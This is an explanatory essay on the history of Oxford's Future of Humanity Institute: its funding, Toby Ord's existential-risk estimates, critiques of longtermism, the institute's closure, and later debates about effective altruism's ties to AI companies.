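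Open Philanthropy thought, however, that much of FHI's most important work was due to Bostrom, whose own research already had funding and who gave junior staff little guidance. Extra money might therefore achieve much less per pound than earlier funding had. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about FHI's technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology, and about its experience of policy work.

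A far larger award followed sixteen months later, again with Beckstead as investigator. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* puts it at up to £13,428,434 over three years, more than four times FHI's spending in 2017. The biggest parts were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme, biosecurity, and research on how governments and companies should manage AI. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the award as the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, with £6 million committed at the start and more to follow as FHI hired people.

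FHI never spent a large part of its grant money. Sandberg blames the faculty, which had too few administrators to handle hiring and later froze it. The grant totals therefore overstate how much research the money funded. FHI continued to train researchers, and in 2021 it received another $3.1 million for those early in their careers, according to Open Philanthropy's list of grants. These researchers could spend two years at FHI, and several went on to advise governments on technology.

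### The Precipice

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, two weeks before Britain's first pandemic lockdown. Sandberg calls it the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, although the astronomer Martin Rees had covered many of the same dangers in *Our Final Century* (2003). Ord differs from Rees mainly in using more moral philosophy and estimating the probability of each risk.

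Ord offers five grounds for protecting humanity's future, so that readers who reject one may accept another:

- The present: a catastrophe could kill everyone now alive.
- The future: it would destroy everything that later generations could have had.
- The past: our ancestors left us knowledge and institutions that we have a duty to pass on.
- Character: a civilisation that gambles with its own survival lacks prudence and patience, much as a reckless person does.
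- Cosmic significance: if there is no other intelligent life within reach, our extinction would leave a large part of the universe without anyone to understand or care for it.

Bostrom had already appealed briefly to our debt to earlier generations. The last ground draws on research Ord did at FHI with Sandberg and the engineer Eric Drexler. They found that we know too little about the origins of life to rule out that the universe is nearly empty. Of the five grounds, the present does the most to widen the book's appeal. If Ord's numbers are roughly right, readers don't need a view about trillions of future people to think the world spends too little on preventing catastrophe.

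His estimates cover the hundred years after he wrote:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
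| Total | 1 in 6 |

The natural risks have the firmest evidence behind them. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if nature had posed even a 1% risk in each of them, the chance of our getting this far would be about two in a billion. (The argument needs care, because nobody would be here to do the sum if we had died out. FHI had studied that problem for years, and Ord and Snyder-Beattie allowed for it in a paper of 2019.)

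No comparable record exists for AI or engineered viruses. Ord presents those figures as his own judgement and warns that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. AI accounts for more than half of his famous "one in six" total, which would be roughly one in twelve without it. The total therefore largely reflects one philosopher's opinion about AI in 2020, however well informed.

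Ord returned to the subject in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024). He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions paths now looked less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen with the invasion of Ukraine and the decline of arms control. For pandemics and AI, he saw some developments that raised the risk and others that lowered it. He did not give new numerical estimates.

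Governments noticed *The Precipice*. Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General on existential risk and future generations, and wrote a piece on existential risk for the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. In 2021 he and others at FHI helped write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a British minister praised in a speech. The same year, Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted *The Precipice* at the UN General Assembly. But Johnson was calling for action on climate change, and Ord considers AI a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. The quotation is therefore better evidence of Ord's fame than of his influence on policy.

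### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, who worked at the Global Priorities Institute, argued in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) that high estimates of existential risk like Ord's can badly weaken the case for longtermism, even though they seem to strengthen it.

Suppose that every century we survive is equally valuable and that existential risk stays at one in six per century for ever. We have a 5/6 chance of surviving this century, a 25/36 chance of surviving the next one as well, and so on. These chances add up to five, so the future is worth five centuries in expectation. If we removed all of this century's risk, we would be certain to survive it, and the same five expected centuries would follow. The total would be six, a gain of one century's worth of value.

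A gain of one century is still a great deal. It is as good as making the present century go twice as well, and it would include saving the people now alive. But no real programme removes all the risk, and one that cut it by a hundredth would add only a hundredth of a century. A higher risk doesn't make removing it more valuable. If the risk were one in three every century, the future would be worth two expected centuries, and removing this century's risk would again add one. The gain is no longer astronomical because a species that faces such odds every century almost certainly won't last long enough to have a vast future. At one in six, its chance of surviving even 10,000 years is about one in 80 million.

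Longtermists usually reply that the risk will not stay this high. Ord thinks we are in an unusually dangerous period, which began with nuclear weapons and will end when humanity either learns to manage its own power or destroys itself. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 after this century, which is Ord's estimate for natural risks, removing this century's risk would add about 1,667 centuries instead of one.

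This reply depends on how far and how soon the risk falls. A fall to 1% per century would be a huge improvement by Ord's standards, but the gain would be only about 17 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries before the risk dropped to one in 10,000, the gain would be about 53 centuries. So anyone who accepts Ord's estimate and still wants the far future to outweigh everything else has to show that the risk will soon become extremely small and stay that way for a very long time.

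Nobody has shown this yet. Ord is right that such a high risk can't last for ever, but it would also end if we died out. Settling other planets would protect us from an asteroid but perhaps not from a hostile AI, which could follow us there. While an intern at FHI, Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled an economy in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer, so that risk may rise for a time and then fall. Bostrom, however, suggested in 2019 that there may be a level of technology at which civilisations are almost certain to be devastated unless they learn to coordinate globally. If he is right, surviving the dangers we know about would not be enough to make the following centuries safe.

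## Why did FHI close, and what became of its ideas?

The Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's home within Oxford, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. The hiring freeze came late that year and shocked the staff, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. It was still in place when Boris Johnson quoted *The Precipice* in 2021.

A hiring freeze was especially damaging because FHI employed researchers on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg estimates that only about 30% of them were offered an extension, so FHI had to keep hiring new people. Its AI governance team, by then its largest, left in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

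### The quarrel with the faculty

Oxford has never explained the decision in public. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been difficult. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the same general statement, and Chris Timpson, who had become chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Almost everything known about the dispute therefore comes from people who worked at FHI.

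In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg reports that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Staff jokingly named this amount of work "the Oxford". Administrative obstacles also blocked some research. Jan Kulveit had led a COVID-19 forecasting project in the first wave of the pandemic and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to pay, but part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and accepting it through the university proved too difficult.

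However, FHI was difficult to host. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run its administration, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough's examples are minor. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. But FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

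Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame. He writes that it did not invest enough in university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure after outgrowing it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the training programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote a letter to Bostrom praising his intellectual leadership but criticising him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff say annoyed Oxford.

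There is good evidence of the freeze, the refusal to renew contracts and years of friction, but not of the faculty's motive. Every former employee Ough interviewed believed that the faculty meant to stifle FHI, and they may be right, but nobody has published a document that shows it. The faculty had enough reason to stop FHI growing, since it had to administer an institute bigger than itself and got little it valued in return.

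### Bostrom's email

Some people have blamed the closure on a scandal. In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent in 1996 to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to improve human biology and extend life. In a discussion about offensive ways of phrasing things, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. In the apology, he called the email disgusting and said it had never represented his views. Many readers thought the apology made matters worse, because he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

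Cherwell's report on the closure mentioned both this controversy and the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried after FTX collapsed. Neither can have started FHI's decline, because FTX failed in November 2022 and the email surfaced two months later, when the freeze was more than two years old and the governance team had already left. Either could have made the faculty less willing to renew contracts in late 2023, or left FHI with fewer defenders, but that is a guess.

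### Where the people went

In its farewell message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, FHI claimed that AI labs, governments and non-profits had taken up topics that once struggled on the margins of a single philosophy department. This is plainly true of AI. Allan Dafoe, who founded the governance team, went to Google DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel, one of its first members, became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike, an FHI alumnus, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

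Bostrom set up a small non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, the successor to the school that first funded FHI. Sandberg is affiliated with the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm and is also research lead of an Oxford programme directed by the physicist Shivaji Sondhi. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists Ord as an affiliate of the same programme and Bostrom as a speaker in May 2026. All three therefore still have some connection with the university, but the programme mainly runs small-group discussions and does not replace an institute of 40 people.

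The philosophical side has fared worse. The Global Priorities Institute, where Greaves and MacAskill wrote their case for strong longtermism, closed in July 2025. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who worked there, now leads a Global Priorities Research Group at the London School of Economics (LSE). LSE describes the group's subject as ethical prioritisation, or how people and institutions should allocate their resources.

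The group is still small. In autumn 2026 it advertised two four-year research posts, ideally starting in September 2027. According to LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, the group's mission is to study the world's most pressing problems, with particular attention to what impartial concern for wellbeing implies. That description does not mention the far future, and experience of work on AI is "desirable but not essential" for the posts. Greaves is due to speak at a workshop at LSE in December 2026. According to PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, it will cover advanced AI, the weight we should give to different kinds of minds, and the foundations of prioritisation.

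### Better Futures

MacAskill went to Forethought, a non-profit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of very capable AI. There he published *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays that is the largest revision of longtermism since FHI closed. He argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much effort as making survival more likely.

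The argument uses a simple model, EV ≈ S × F. The expected value of the future is roughly the chance that we survive the coming dangers (S) multiplied by how good the future will be if we do (F), measured here as a share of the best future we could achieve. If S is 80% and F is 10%, we can expect 8% of the possible value. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making a surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

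The result depends on F being low. If F were 90%, removing threats to survival would gain 18 points and perfecting the future only eight. MacAskill therefore has to show that a merely pleasant future would fall far short of the best one. He argues that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and that even the utopias most people imagine would miss almost all of the possible value. For example, a rich and free civilisation might mistreat billions of conscious machines without realising this was wrong.

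He also doubts that society will reach one of these futures unaided. People with different values could trade and compromise, which improves the odds, but he still expects the default outcome to be poor. He answers the worry that our influence will fade over such long periods by arguing that several events that could plausibly happen soon would have lasting and predictable effects.

MacAskill treats the size of a problem as only one consideration, alongside how neglected it is and how easily people can make progress on it, so he does not conclude that flourishing matters 36 times as much as survival. The case for working on flourishing is weakest on ease of progress. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree deeply about what an ideal civilisation would be like, and an effort to steer towards one person's ideal could take the world further from everyone else's.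 Readers who think that a peaceful, prosperous world of ordinary human lives is close to the best possible will also set F high, so survival remains their priority.

In the series, MacAskill builds on Beckstead's idea of trajectory changes and departs from Bostrom's maxipok. MacAskill and Guive Assadi later criticised that rule by name in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They argue that maxipok makes sense only if almost all futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. If many futures lie in between, someone who follows the rule will pass up chances to turn a mediocre but lasting settlement into a much better one.

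Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. A future with F at 10% may well be a "flawed realisation", one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe, in which case maxipok gives us a reason to avoid it. But maxipok gives no reason to raise F from 50% to 70%, and the criticism is right on this point, as Beckstead's similar one was.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

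Bostrom has moved in a different direction, asking in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) when we should build AI far more capable than humans if we consider only the interests of people alive today. The question goes back to his 2003 remarks on person-affecting views.

He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death was that of a healthy young adult, life expectancy might be about 1,400 years. Judged by expected years of life alone, building it would be better than never building it unless the chance that it would kill everyone exceeded 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

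That figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, but the practical choice is usually between building it now and waiting until it is safer. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so a year's delay would deprive about 0.75% of those alive of their chance at a very long life. On this rough calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, and a reduction of one percentage point justifies a delay of a year or two. In *Astronomical Waste*, which counted future generations fully, the same reduction justified a delay of about 10 million years.

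Bostrom's models also allow for a better quality of life, discounting of later years, and safety research that yields less over time. In many versions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He deliberately leaves out future generations, so he is not retracting his earlier work, but the paper does show how much the case for caution depended on them. It also relies heavily on assuming that superintelligence would soon cure ageing; without the extra centuries of life, existing people would have far less to gain from haste.

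### AI first, longtermism second

Effective altruist organisations now talk more about AI and less about the far future. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people work towards a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had already renamed its longtermist programmes "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023. It still gives heavily to global health and farm animal welfare, so it has not narrowed its focus to AI as 80,000 Hours has. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety research focused on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, at $336 million.

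The change of emphasis makes sense. Even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within a few decades means 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, and the argument from trillions of future lives puts many donors off. Longtermism still matters when the options are harder to compare, such as when choosing whether to reduce a risk that would kill most people or one that would kill everyone, or when considering MacAskill's attempts to improve the future if humanity survives.

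Some effective altruists think the movement is losing its identity. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, complains that people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, as though they had no further use for the movement once it had led them to the right problem. MacAskill proposed a compromise that year in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He wants effective altruists to help with the whole transition to a society with AGI, including neglected questions such as the welfare and character of AI systems, their effect on what people believe, and the danger that a few people will use them to take power.

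Joseph Carlsmith now works on one of these questions. He left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He has moved from FHI to its largest funder and then to an AI company, a path that critics of the movement find alarming.

### The critics

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, objects to the ideology itself. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres argues that transhumanism, longtermism, effective altruism and several related movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and share a hope of remaking or replacing humanity through technology. The personal connections are real. Ough (2025) notes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom, Sandberg and Eric Drexler were all Extropians, and that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association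 in 1998. But Beckstead's four assumptions do not involve enhancing anyone, and people can accept them without being interested in transhumanism. The history is a reason to examine the arguments closely, but it cannot show that they fail.

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes further, calling effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic basically part of it. Torres feared that the company's IPO would bring the movement billions of dollars. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, reports that the IPO made billionaires and multimillionaires of staff who are effective altruists or sympathetic to them. It is not yet known how much of this money they will give away, or to what.

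In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Bostrom counted only minds running on computers in his larger estimate of astronomical waste, and a strict total utilitarian has no reason to prefer human minds to equally happy artificial ones. Most longtermists are not strict total utilitarians, and Bostrom himself concluded that safety should come first. Still, longtermists have often treated safety for "intelligent life" and safety for human beings as the same aim, although they are different.

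On the day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Carlsmith's move and the new fortunes at Anthropic both support the claim that the movement is too close to AI companies. People who own shares in an AI company, or hope for donations from those who do, have a financial reason to judge it kindly, even if they are sincere.

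A month earlier, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, had answered the cruder accusation that AI companies warn of disaster to raise their share price or to get the government to shut out their rivals. He points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. This is good evidence that the fear is genuine and widespread, but it does not address Williams's complaint, which would hold even if every warning were honest.

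Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes how the Trump administration attacks the movement from the opposite side, for spreading AI "doom". Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student-run *Stanford Review*, alleges that effective altruists used a network of charities, research groups and political committees to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. Organised campaigning for a policy is ordinary politics, though voters are entitled to know who pays for it. Wang's allegation is compatible with Williams's, since Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves suggested coordinating to slow AI progress while they continue to build more powerful systems.
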